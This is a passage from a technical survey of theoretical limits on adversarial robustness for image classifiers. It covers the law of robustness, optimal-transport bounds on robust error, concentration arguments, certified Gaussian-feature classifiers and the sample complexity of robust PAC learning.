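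Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and allow any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The lower bound then falls to order ε·√(n/p), without the factor √d. They suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough for a robust fit, but a lower bound cannot show that. As Peter (2026) notes in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Wu and colleagues also prove that fitting below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters. For any model that fits this well, ε·√(n/p) is therefore at most a constant, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound never forces the function to be steep.

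Their other bound holds for functions with any number of parameters. Fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order ε·n^(1/d), because n points in a ball cannot all be far apart and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. Smooth fits are therefore impossible when n grows faster than every exponential function of d. But for CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, and with the constants in the proof, the bound cannot exceed 1 unless n is above 768^d.

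Peter studies distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For larger models, the proved bound drops to order n√d/p, which no longer rules out a smooth fit with n√d parameters. This drop is unavoidable for some distributions, including one whose coordinates are independent Laplace variables.

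### Numbers for image data

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. Because images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, the two researchers replace d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then requires about 1 to 9 million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from 10% to 90% at about 0.2 million parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

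| Data set | Images n | nd, counting all input numbers | nd, with an effective dimension | Networks for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 47 million | 1–9 million | 0.2–3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 154 million | – | 64–256 million (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet, full collection | 14 million | about 3 trillion | 10–100 billion | 2 billion (LipNeXt) |

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust models for ImageNet may not exist yet because networks are about a hundred times too small. But the usual 1,000-class training set has only 1.28 million images, which lowers the estimate of the size needed to between 1 and 10 billion parameters. LipNeXt's parameter count is already in that range.

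These comparisons set the constant in the law to 1, but the proved constants are much smaller. For c = 1, Peter gives an explicit bound of (ε/512)·√(nd/Q), where Q is p times a logarithm plus a small term. With coin-flip labels and p = n, this bound is below 0.11 for d = 3,072 and below 0.76 even for images of 224 by 224 pixels. These values add nothing, because any function that takes the values −1 and 1 inside a ball of radius 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

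Real labels are also much less noisy than coin flips. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in widely used data sets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If that share of ±1 labels were flipped at random, ν would be 0.13 and ε/√ν would be at most 0.36, so the bound would shrink by almost two thirds.

### A law for classifiers

Since rescaling a score changes L but no answer, L alone does not measure a classifier's robustness. von Berg and colleagues replace it with class stability S, the average robust radius over the data distribution. They consider a finite collection of two-class classifiers and let p be the logarithm of their number, which plays the role of the parameter count. Let e₀ be the lowest error rate that any of them has on the whole population. If p ≥ n and the data have isoperimetry, then with high probability every classifier with a training error of at most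 e₀ − ε has

S < max{ (K/ε)·√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·ln(2K/ε)) },

where K is a constant. The theorem also requires e₀ ≥ ε, a large enough n and some mild regularity. With p close to n, the average radius is at most of order 1/√d, and keeping it constant as d grows takes about nd parameters.

The proof applies isoperimetry to the signed distance function, which is 1-Lipschitz and therefore varies by only about 1/√d on a single isoperimetric distribution. A classifier with S much larger than that must give nearly all inputs the same label. Combining a large average radius with accuracy on balanced classes again requires a mixture of such distributions, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to mixtures.

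Finite collections do not cover models with continuous parameters, where a tiny parameter change can flip every label. For example, the labels given by the score w·tanh(x) all flip when w changes sign, although the boundary stays at x = 0. For such models, von Berg and colleagues bound the average radius that the Lipschitz certificate proves, which is the average of |g(x)|/L(g), where g is the score and L(g) is its Lipschitz constant. This average obeys the same law up to a logarithmic factor, so a model that fits noisy labels with far fewer than nd parameters cannot have a large average certified radius.

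Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used networks of increasing width, trained to at least 99% training accuracy, and attacks to estimate S from above. S rose with width and then levelled off, roughly as test accuracy did. The same trend appeared in networks with step-shaped activations, whose scores are discontinuous. On synthetic Gaussian data with a large variance, which weakens isoperimetry, S fell for the widest networks.

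The trend agrees with the law but does not test its threshold, because the largest fully connected CIFAR-10 network had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd.

Smoothness on the training set does not guarantee robustness on new inputs either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, use squared error and let an attacker move each input by up to r. If a model with Lipschitz constant L has training error ν − ε without an attack, its training error under attack is at most (√(ν − ε) + L·r)², while its error on new inputs is at least ν. A smoother fit to noise, meaning one with a smaller L, therefore has a larger guaranteed minimum gap between training and test error under attack.

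### Robust networks for noise-free labels

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any n separated points with robust radius r. This number depends on ρ = r/R*. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and an additive term d for the connections to the input.

| ρ | Corresponding radius on CIFAR-10 | Parameters that suffice |
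|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | up to 10⁻⁷ | √n |
| up to 1/(5√d) | up to 0.005 | n·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with an arbitrarily small share of errors |
| larger, below 1 | above 0.005 | n·d²·ρ⁴ |

Fitting the points without any robustness already takes about √n parameters. Very small radii require no more than that, but larger radii do. Kim and colleagues construct data for which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) units. In the simplest case, the data are the origin with one label and the d unit vectors along the axes with the other, so R* = ½. The output of a first layer with m units does not change when the input moves parallel to some subspace of dimension at least d − m. At least one of these unit vectors lies within √(m/d) of that subspace. If ρ exceeded √(m/d), the layer would give the same output for some point in the ball around that vector and some point in the ball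 around the origin.

For CIFAR-10's n, d and R*, this bound requires 31 units at radius 36/255 and about 275 at 108/255. Both amount to fewer than a million weights, far fewer than current networks have. The formula for sufficient size gives about 47 million parameters at the smaller radius and 3.8 billion at the larger, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These networks may also be steep between the balls, so a Lipschitz certificate may not prove their radius.

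A network may need far more parameters when it must be robust on a whole population. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) construct two well-separated classes that a hyperplane divides perfectly, yet any robust ReLU network for them must be exponentially large in d. They place a grid of points in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K values per coordinate, and label each grid position arbitrarily. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other.

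A linear classifier can label unperturbed points using only the last coordinate. But a perturbation can set that coordinate to exactly ½, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the grid position alone. There are 2^(K^(d−1)) possible labellings, and a ReLU network's capacity to produce different labellings grows only polynomially with its size. For some labellings, every network that is too small therefore has a robust error above a fixed positive constant, even if r is a tiny fraction of R*.

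With CIFAR-10's dimension and ℓ∞ separation, the formula gives more than 10^300 parameters. If the data instead lie on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove that the required size is exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. For MNIST, estimates of k are slightly above 10.

### Whether size explains the small radii

The law of robustness does not explain the shortfall on CIFAR-10. With LipNeXt's 64 to 256 million parameters, √(nd/p) is between 0.8 and 1.5, so the law does not rule out a smooth fit. Enlarging the network within that range also did not help at the larger radii. The gains from width on ImageNet are consistent with the law, but larger networks often predict better for other reasons.

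Reaching nd parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network, remained sensitive to perturbations however many parameters they had. In the setting studied, certain models based on the neural tangent kernel did become robust at about nd parameters.

A model that does not fit the noise is also exempt from the law. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping improved robustness.

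Li and colleagues conjecture that networks have low robust accuracy on test images because their capacity is limited. Capacity is not the obstacle on CIFAR-10's own images, since a network that Yang and colleagues trained on all 60,000 of them, including the test images, withstood attacks on nearly every test image. That experiment doesn't settle the conjecture for photographs in general, but a grid with arbitrary labels is not evidence that photographs have a similar structure.

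## Limits set by the data distribution

R* depends on the two closest points of different classes in a finite set. In a whole population, inputs of different classes may come arbitrarily close, if only rarely, so there may be no radius that is safe for all of them. Certified accuracy at a given radius r cannot exceed one minus the smallest robust error that any classifier can achieve at r, and the data distribution alone determines that minimum. With two classes, requiring a proof does not lower this limit, because the signed distance function of the best classifier certifies its full robust radius.

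### Matching the two classes

Suppose two classes are equally likely, and let m(r) be the largest share of each class that can be paired one-to-one with inputs of the other class at most 2r away. The smallest possible robust error at radius r is m(r)/2.

Bhagoji and colleagues proved this with optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost is 1 for moves longer than 2r and 0 for all others, so the lowest total cost is 1 − m(r). Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019).

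The lower bound on the error follows from the midpoint argument. The midpoint of two paired inputs is within r of both, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them, so at least half of the paired inputs count as errors. The matching upper bound follows from a duality theorem, by which inputs with a total probability of m(r)/2 can be removed so that no two remaining inputs from different classes are within 2r of each other. The balls of radius r around the remaining inputs then do not overlap across classes, so a classifier can label each ball correctly.

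In the earlier example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label changes at 0.5. Shifting the inputs between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 upwards by 2r pairs each with an input from the other class. The shifted inputs make up a fraction 4r of their class, so the smallest robust error is 2r. At r = 0.03 this is 0.06, less than half the robust error of 0.13 for the classifier with the misplaced threshold.

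At r = 0, m(r)/2 is the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can have on unperturbed inputs. It is above zero only if some inputs can belong to either class. As r grows, the minimum error under perturbation rises until every input is paired with one from the other class. After that, no classifier can do better than random guessing.

The limit depends on how error is defined. Robust error compares the classifier's prediction for the perturbed input with the original input's label. Pydi and Jog point out that some papers instead compare it with the correct label of the perturbed input. Under that definition, a classifier that follows the true labelling rule has no error at any radius, so the limit disappears.

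### Two Gaussian classes

Let both classes be Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, and let their means be a distance Δ apart. To find the best pairing, shift one class by 2r towards the other and pair the inputs where the two densities overlap. The overlap gives a smallest robust error of

Φ(−(Δ/2 − r)/s) for r below Δ/2, and ½ from there on.

The plane halfway between the means achieves exactly this error, so it is the best classifier at every radius up to Δ/2. For Δ = 4s the values are these:

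| Radius r | 0 | 0.5s | s | 1.5s | 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest robust error | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

The table can also be read in reverse to find the largest radius for each tolerated error. With Δ = 4s and a tolerated error of 5%, the largest radius is 0.36s.

When the classes differ in width, the best boundary depends on the perturbation radius r. Take two one-dimensional Gaussians centred at 0 with standard deviations 1 and 2. The best classifier for unperturbed inputs assigns everything within 1.36 of the centre to the narrow class and has an error of 34%. At r = 0.5 its robust error is 52%, worse than guessing. Pydi and Jog's formula gives 2.35 as the best boundary for that radius, which lowers the robust error to 46%.

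The limit also depends on the norm. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case of ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to r, where the classes have means μ and −μ and the same independent noise in every coordinate. The best attack moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by r. Coordinates with magnitude smaller than r move only as far as zero, and then carry no information about the class.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, one coordinate has a mean of 2, and 3,071 others have means of 0.1. A classifier that uses all the coordinates errs on about two unperturbed inputs in a billion, but its robust error at r = 0.1 is 26%. A classifier that uses only the coordinate with mean 2 has a robust error of 2.9% at the same radius, the lowest possible, but errs on 2.3% of unperturbed inputs. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict in this distribution, however much data or computing time is available.

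### Bounds computed for images

For a finite set of images, the matching algorithm described earlier finds the best pairing exactly. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to one pair of classes from each of three data sets. Training against ℓ2 attacks worked up to a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, but stopped converging beyond 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the CIFAR-10 classes are the furthest apart, since reducing the best classifier to guessing takes a larger radius for them than for the other two pairs. In the ℓ∞ norm, all three pairs were so well separated that the bounds were not very informative.

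With more than two classes, the linear program of Dai and colleagues needs a constraint for every group of images from different classes that all lie within r of a common input. Ten classes of 5,000 images each give about 10³⁷ candidate groups. Dai and colleagues therefore ignore groups above a chosen size, which can only lower the computed error. Ignoring them amounts to giving the classifier a short list of classes that includes the right one. Solving each pair of classes separately and combining the results is faster but gives a very loose bound.

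An upper bound on the smallest possible error comes from extending a theorem that guarantees a minimum number of points that can be chosen from a graph with no two joined by an edge. At the radii used in practice, the lower and upper bounds nearly coincide. With more than two classes, trained networks fall much further short of the optimum than they do with two.

These figures are for the images used in the computation. On average, they understate the smallest error achievable on the whole population, because the best classifier for a sample can adapt to that sample. For the CIFAR-10 training set, the computed error is zero at every radius below R*.

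### When a best classifier exists

There may be no classifier with the lowest possible error, because for every classifier there could be a better one. For ordinary error, choosing the likelier class separately at each input gives a best classifier. This doesn't guarantee the lowest robust error, because robust error at x depends on the classifier's answers throughout the ball around x.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, prove that for any distribution over two classes, a best classifier exists against an attacker who can choose any perturbation of length at most r in the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. They also show that for at least one such classifier, every input lies in a ball of radius r whose points all get the same label. The input need not be at the centre of the ball, so its robust radius can be smaller than r. Any classifier that uses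 more than one label has inputs near its boundary, so none can give every input a robust radius of r.

For ℓ2 perturbations, a theorem of Lewicka and Peres implies that the boundary of such a classifier has no corners. Leino gave a right-angled corner as an example of a boundary that piecewise-linear scores cannot certify exactly, but curved boundaries cause the same difficulty.

### A bound from Bayes error

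In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) find a far lower limit for images. They calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 cannot exceed 67.49%. The best result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

1. Estimate the density of each class by placing a small bump over every training image and adding up the bumps.
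2. Blur the densities by averaging them over all perturbations of size at most r.
3. Give each input the label that is likeliest after blurring, then blur the labelled density again. Every input that now receives density from two classes counts as an error.
4. Among the other inputs, add the probability that the likeliest label is wrong.

Later results at this norm and radius come close to the limit. The standard network that α,β-CROWN verified has a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a true robust accuracy of at most 72.6%. Salman and colleagues used smoothing and extra data to certify 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This implies a certified accuracy of at least 63% here, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43 on these images. Neither certified accuracy exceeds 67.49%, but both are lower bounds, so the true robust accuracies could be higher.

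The formula does not rule out a higher value, because it is not a valid upper bound. Consider two equally likely points on a line with different labels, 2.5r apart. A threshold halfway between them gives both a radius of 1.25r, so the smallest robust error at r is zero, but the formula gives 25%. The formula weights inputs by their density after the first blur, which reaches a distance of r from each point, while the second blur carries the other point's label to a distance of 2r. It therefore gives a positive error whenever the two points are less than 3r apart, although error is unavoidable only when they are less than 2r apart.

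The theorem behind the blurring also fails. Zhang and Sun argue that training for certified robustness amounts to fitting the blurred distribution. But their proof uses the share of perturbations classified correctly, while certified robustness requires all of them to be, and the two criteria can favour different classifiers. For example, suppose a point of class A at 0 has probability 0.4, and points of class B at −1.5r and 1.5r have probability 0.3 each. The best classifier for the blurred distribution answers A wherever the blurred densities overlap, so only the point of class A is robust and robust accuracy is 0.4. A classifier that answers B in the overlaps makes both points of class B robust and reaches 0.6.

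For CIFAR-10, most of the calculated error comes from the bumps used to estimate each class's density. At r = 2/255, 3r is 0.024, while the closest two images from different classes, among all 60,000, are 0.212 apart. The formula would therefore give an error of zero if applied to the images themselves. The calculated error is 32.5% because the estimated densities of different classes overlap, and the amount of overlap depends on the width of the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, 5,000 images per class are too few to determine the density between them.

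The Bayes error alone limits robust accuracy only slightly. Zhang and Sun put it at 3.1% to 5.2% for their two image data sets, and even the higher figure would allow a robust accuracy of 94.8%. They also consider a stricter definition, under which an input fails if its label is at all uncertain. This matters because human annotators disagreed on more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling. But researchers measure certified accuracy against a single recorded label for each image, so the stricter limit does not apply to it. A classifier exists that has a certified accuracy of 100% at 2/255 on the recorded test labels.

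### The concentration argument

Other researchers use the geometry of high-dimensional space to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines this geometry with optimal transport. Shafahi and colleagues give the clearest case, in which inputs lie on the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and distance is measured along its surface.

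Take a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. The inputs with other labels then cover at least half. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, the set of points further than r from such a region is largest when the region is a hemisphere. What remains is a cap, and its share of the sphere is at most

½·cos^(d−2)(r) ≤ ½·exp(−(d − 2)r²/2).

If the density of the class is nowhere more than α times that of an even spread, the cap contains at most α times this share of the class. The probability that an input of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within r is therefore at least

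1 − (α/2)·exp(−(d − 2)r²/2).

For d = 3,072, r = 0.1 and a class spread evenly over half the sphere, α is 2, and at most two inputs in ten million are both classified correctly and robust. The bound holds for every classifier, including one that always predicts the true label.

Almost no new input could be robust at radius 0.1, but the training data would not show this. R* is about 0.7 for random points on the sphere, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would be robust at that radius on every training point.

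The conclusion depends on α. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) restates a similar bound for inputs in the unit cube, where pixel values lie. Let U be the highest density of a class, on a scale where the uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. At most a fraction U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr) of the class can be both correctly classified and robust at ℓ2 radius r. At r = 2 this fraction is 2.8·10⁻⁷·U.

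U must be very large for photographs. Salman and colleagues certified 18% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2. The bound does not apply to a class whose label covers more than half the cube, but at most one of the ten labels can cover that much. Even if every image in that class was certified, about 9% of the images in the other nine classes must have been certified too. Some class must therefore have a density more than 300,000 times that of a uniform distribution.

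### Data confined to small sets

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give a distribution on the sphere for which the bound is vacuous because α is infinite. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, with distances from P uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1, so its density grows without limit towards P. Class 2 is uniformly distributed over the rest of the sphere.

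A plane that cuts off the cap around P separates the classes robustly, and it can even be placed well outside class 1. If the classifier assigns class 1 to exactly the points within 0.6 of P, every class 1 input has a radius of at least 0.5. A class 2 input can have a smaller radius only if it lies within 1.1 of P, and the probability of that is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ for d = 3,072.

Pal and colleagues also prove that robustness requires some concentration of the data. Suppose all inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at radius r. Then, for some class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its inputs lies in a set whose volume is at most e^(−dr) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class. This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which implies that removing all points within r of a region's boundary leaves at most (1 − r)^d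 of its volume, and (1 − r)^d ≤ e^(−dr).

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves only 4·10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. The condition is also not sufficient, because two classes may occupy the same small set.

Pal and colleagues show that some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ if each class has a set that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of the class's inputs lies within 2r of another class's set. This is the separation condition for training points with a few exceptions allowed, and it does not provide a way to find the sets.

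Two thin slabs that cross at a right angle meet the condition. Suppose the first coordinate of class 1 and the second coordinate of class 2 lie within w/2 of zero, and each class's other coordinates are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Conflicts arise only near the crossing, so the robust error can be as low as w/2 + 2r in any dimension.

The slabs are an example of data near low-dimensional linear subspaces. Pal and colleagues build a practical classifier for such data. They assume that the training points lie exactly on one subspace per class and that combinations of these points can represent every clean input. The classifier's certified regions are polyhedra whose faces and edges depend on selected training points.

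A simple version shows where the polyhedra come from. One can write an input as a weighted sum of training points, choosing the weights with the smallest total absolute value. Finding these weights is a linear program, and the solution typically uses only a few training points. The same points remain optimal for every input that combines them with weights of the same signs, and these inputs form a cone. If these points all belong to one class and the classifier returns that class, its output is constant on the cone. The cone extends without limit in some directions, so it can include perturbations far larger than the radius of any certified ball around the input.

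On MNIST, Pal and colleagues found some perturbations that their method certifies and randomized smoothing does not. Smoothing also had strengths, so they combined the two methods. Photographs of varied objects are much more complex than MNIST images or the data their method assumes.

### Are natural images confined to small sets?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this on pictures of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and images from ten AI generators (ResynthDB). They enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. They then computed λ by setting the box's volume equal to e^(−λd), so a larger λ means a smaller volume. The table gives the average λ across classes and the λ for each whole data set, at image widths of 32 and 96 pixels.

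| Data set | Classes, 32 | Whole set, 32 | Classes, 96 | Whole set, 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 0.43 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.17 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

Such values make the bound for the cube vacuous. But most of the effect is common to all images in a data set, since the box around the whole set is also tiny. Robustness requires classes to be far apart as well as small, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that intractable to test.

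The boxes may also be too small. A box in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. Most classes have only 300 to 1,100 original images, so the researchers rotated, cropped and otherwise altered them to produce at least 30,000 per class. Another image produced this way should still fall outside the box along about two of its axes, and a photograph of a new object would probably do so along many more. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the altered images are localized than that the class is.

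The same researchers attacked 192 networks trained at widths of 64 to 400 pixels and report that adversarial examples become easier to construct at higher resolution, as measured by the average squared change per pixel value. For an EfficientNet trained on VegSeed to resist attacks, the change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 6.7·10⁻⁴ to 2.2·10⁻⁵ as resolution increased. In ℓ2 length, the required change rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2, but distances between images grew about sixfold, so the change became a smaller fraction of those distances. Since the images appear to be localized at every resolution, the concentration argument does not explain this relative decline.

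### Gaussian structure in pretrained features

Raw pixels may be a poor place to look for simple structure. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, first pass each image through a pretrained encoder, a network that turns it into a list of features. They then model the features of each class i as a Gaussian with mean μᵢ, covariance matrix Σᵢ and class probability πᵢ. The score of class i at features z is

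−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − ln det Σᵢ + 2 ln πᵢ.

Statisticians know this classifier as quadratic discriminant analysis. Its scores are quadratic, so a bound on slope and curvature gives a certificate in closed form. If M is the margin at z, moving the features by t lowers the lead over any other class by at most 2ct + κt². Here 2c is the largest slope at z of a difference between the leading score and another, and κ bounds its downward curvature. The certified radius in feature space is therefore

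M / (c + √(c² + κM)).

If all classes have the same covariance matrix, κ is zero and the radius is M/(2c). For two equally likely classes with the same spread in every direction, this radius is the exact distance to the plane halfway between the means, so the classifier reaches the transport limit for two Gaussians.

Dividing by a bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image gives a radius for that image. Finding this bound is the hard step for large encoders, especially those with standard attention layers.

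Features are never exactly Gaussian. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that certified accuracy falls gradually as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true feature distribution and the Gaussian model grows. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 changes the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 or more the inequality gives no useful limit. The theorem therefore predicts accuracy only if the fit is close, which is hard to establish in many dimensions. The certificate for an individual image holds regardless of the fit, because it depends only on the scores and the encoder. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that matches or exceeds that of the best earlier methods.

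## When a robust classifier can be learned from examples

The data distribution determines the lowest robust error any classifier can have, but a learner receives only n examples from it. The number of examples needed depends on what one assumes in advance. Learning theory expresses these assumptions as a *hypothesis class* H, a set of candidate classifiers such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture.

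### Robust PAC learning and VC dimension

A learner is any rule, computable or not, that turns a training set into a classifier. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − α, its classifier's robust error at radius r is at most ε above the lowest in H. H is *robustly PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) at radius r if some learner succeeds on every distribution with a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution. With r = 0, this is ordinary PAC learning. The problem is realizable if some classifier in H has zero robust error.

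The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* V of H is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Classifiers on a line that output 1 from some threshold upwards have V = 1, because none of them can output 1 at one input and 0 at a larger one. Linear classifiers that take d numbers as input have V = d + 1. Ordinary PAC learning with two classes is possible exactly when V is finite. In the realizable case it takes about V/ε examples, and picking any classifier in H that fits the examples needs at most a logarithmic factor more.

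### Why the learner may have to leave the class

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that every class with finite V is robustly learnable, whatever perturbations are allowed, including those in a ball of any radius. It also proves that for some classes with V = 1, a learner that must output a member of H fails no matter how many examples it receives.

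To see why it fails, take 3n inputs whose balls of radius r do not overlap, all with the correct label 1. Each classifier in H outputs 1 everywhere except at n weak points, where it outputs 0. Each weak point lies inside the ball of a different input. H contains one classifier for each choice of n of the 3n inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak point. The VC dimension is 1 because weak points of the same classifier always get equal labels, and weak points of different classifiers never both get the label 0.

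Suppose the data consist of 2n of these inputs, chosen at random. The classifier whose weak points surround the other n inputs has zero robust error. A learner that has received n examples can avoid weak points near them, but it cannot tell which of the remaining inputs belong to the data, and at least half of them do. On average, at least n/2 of the chosen classifier's weak points therefore lie near the data, so its expected robust error is at least (n/2)/(2n), or ¼. Combining such families for every n gives a single class for which no number of examples is enough.

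A learner that is allowed to choose a classifier outside H can choose the one that always outputs 1. A majority vote among any three members of H also always outputs 1, because at most one of them outputs 0 at any point.

The proof of the positive half of the theorem also uses voting. The 2019 learner trains classifiers on small subsets of the examples, each robustly correct on its own subset. It then selects voters by boosting, which focuses each round on the cases that earlier voters got wrong, until at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every allowed perturbation of every training example. This works even with infinitely many perturbations, because a finite set of classifiers can label them in only finitely many patterns.

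About V* of the voters are enough to keep every majority correct, where V* is the dual VC dimension, obtained by exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. The final vote therefore depends on only about V·V* of the training examples. A classifier that fits all the examples but depends on few of them also has low error on new data, so the method needs about V·V*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. This bound can be exponential in V because V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1.

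### No extra examples in the worst case

Two papers removed the exponential in 2026. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* both prove that a constant times (V + ln(1/α))/ε examples are enough in the realizable case. Ordinary learning also needs this many examples in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

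Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner trains a separate classifier from H on each subset of the examples, with each classifier robustly correct on its subset, and takes a majority vote. Their proof is a counting argument on m examples.

1. Leave out each example in turn and take the vote over all subsets of the others. Let q be the number of examples that the vote gets wrong when they are left out. For each of these, fix a perturbed input z at which the vote is wrong.
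2. At least half of the subsets without the example give a wrong answer at z, which is at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets are wrong at q/5 or more of the q perturbed inputs.
3. Classifiers from a class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of errors on q inputs, where e is 2.718…. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least 2^m/(16·(eq/V)^V) subsets.
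4. A subset that contains an example is correct at all its perturbations. All subsets with this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 examples, and only 2^(m−q/5) subsets do.

Together these give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/V)^V, which is false for q above 60V. At most 60V of the m examples are misclassified when left out, so the expected robust error after training on n examples is at most 60V/(n + 1). If no classifier in H is perfectly robust, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that about V/ε² examples bring the robust error within ε of the lowest in H, again as in ordinary learning.

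A vote over all subsets is impractical, but about V* randomly chosen subsets are enough. Montasser proves that, for some classes, a learner that can use H only through robustly fitted classifiers may fail with fewer than V* of them, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, three fitted classifiers are enough.

These theorems guarantee little about classifiers of photographs. With 50,000 examples, the bound 60V/(n + 1) is below 1 only if V is at most 833, but linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 have V = 3,073 and large networks have far more. The bound also applies only to the average over new inputs, so it does not certify a radius at any particular input.

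### Which classes are learnable

A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. For example, if an attacker can turn any input into any other, only constant classifiers can be robust, and a single example shows which constant to choose, even if H contains every classifier and has infinite VC dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found the exact condition under which a robust classifier can be learned from examples. They consider a graph whose nodes are all data sets of size n that some classifier in H fits robustly. An edge joins two data sets if they differ in only one example and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and share an allowed perturbation z. A learner that has received the n − 1 common examples and must label z will be wrong for one of the two data sets. Choosing a direction for every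 edge therefore amounts to choosing a learner, and the best learner keeps the number of examples with outgoing edges small at every node.

Let K be the largest n for which, on some finite part of the graph, every way of directing the edges leaves a node where at least a third of the examples have outgoing edges. H is robustly learnable exactly when K is finite, and learning it in the realizable case takes K/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The three researchers conjectured that K is at most a constant times V, and Montasser proved this in 2026.

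The optimal learner uses the allowed perturbations of inputs outside its training set, whereas adversarial training, which trains on perturbed copies of the examples, uses only those of the training examples. This restriction can make learning fail when V is infinite. Suppose inputs come in pairs with opposite labels, and each pair has a midpoint that an attacker can reach from only one of the two. A learner that has the full list of allowed perturbations can label every midpoint correctly without any examples. A learner that has the list only for its training examples must guess at all other midpoints, and Montasser and colleagues show that its expected robust error is at least 1/6. When the perturbations allowed around each input form a ball of known radius, the learner has the full list.

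### Tolerating a slightly smaller radius

Before 2026, researchers relaxed the learning goal, which reduced the number of examples needed. A tolerant learner's robust error at radius r is compared with the lowest robust error of any classifier in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r.

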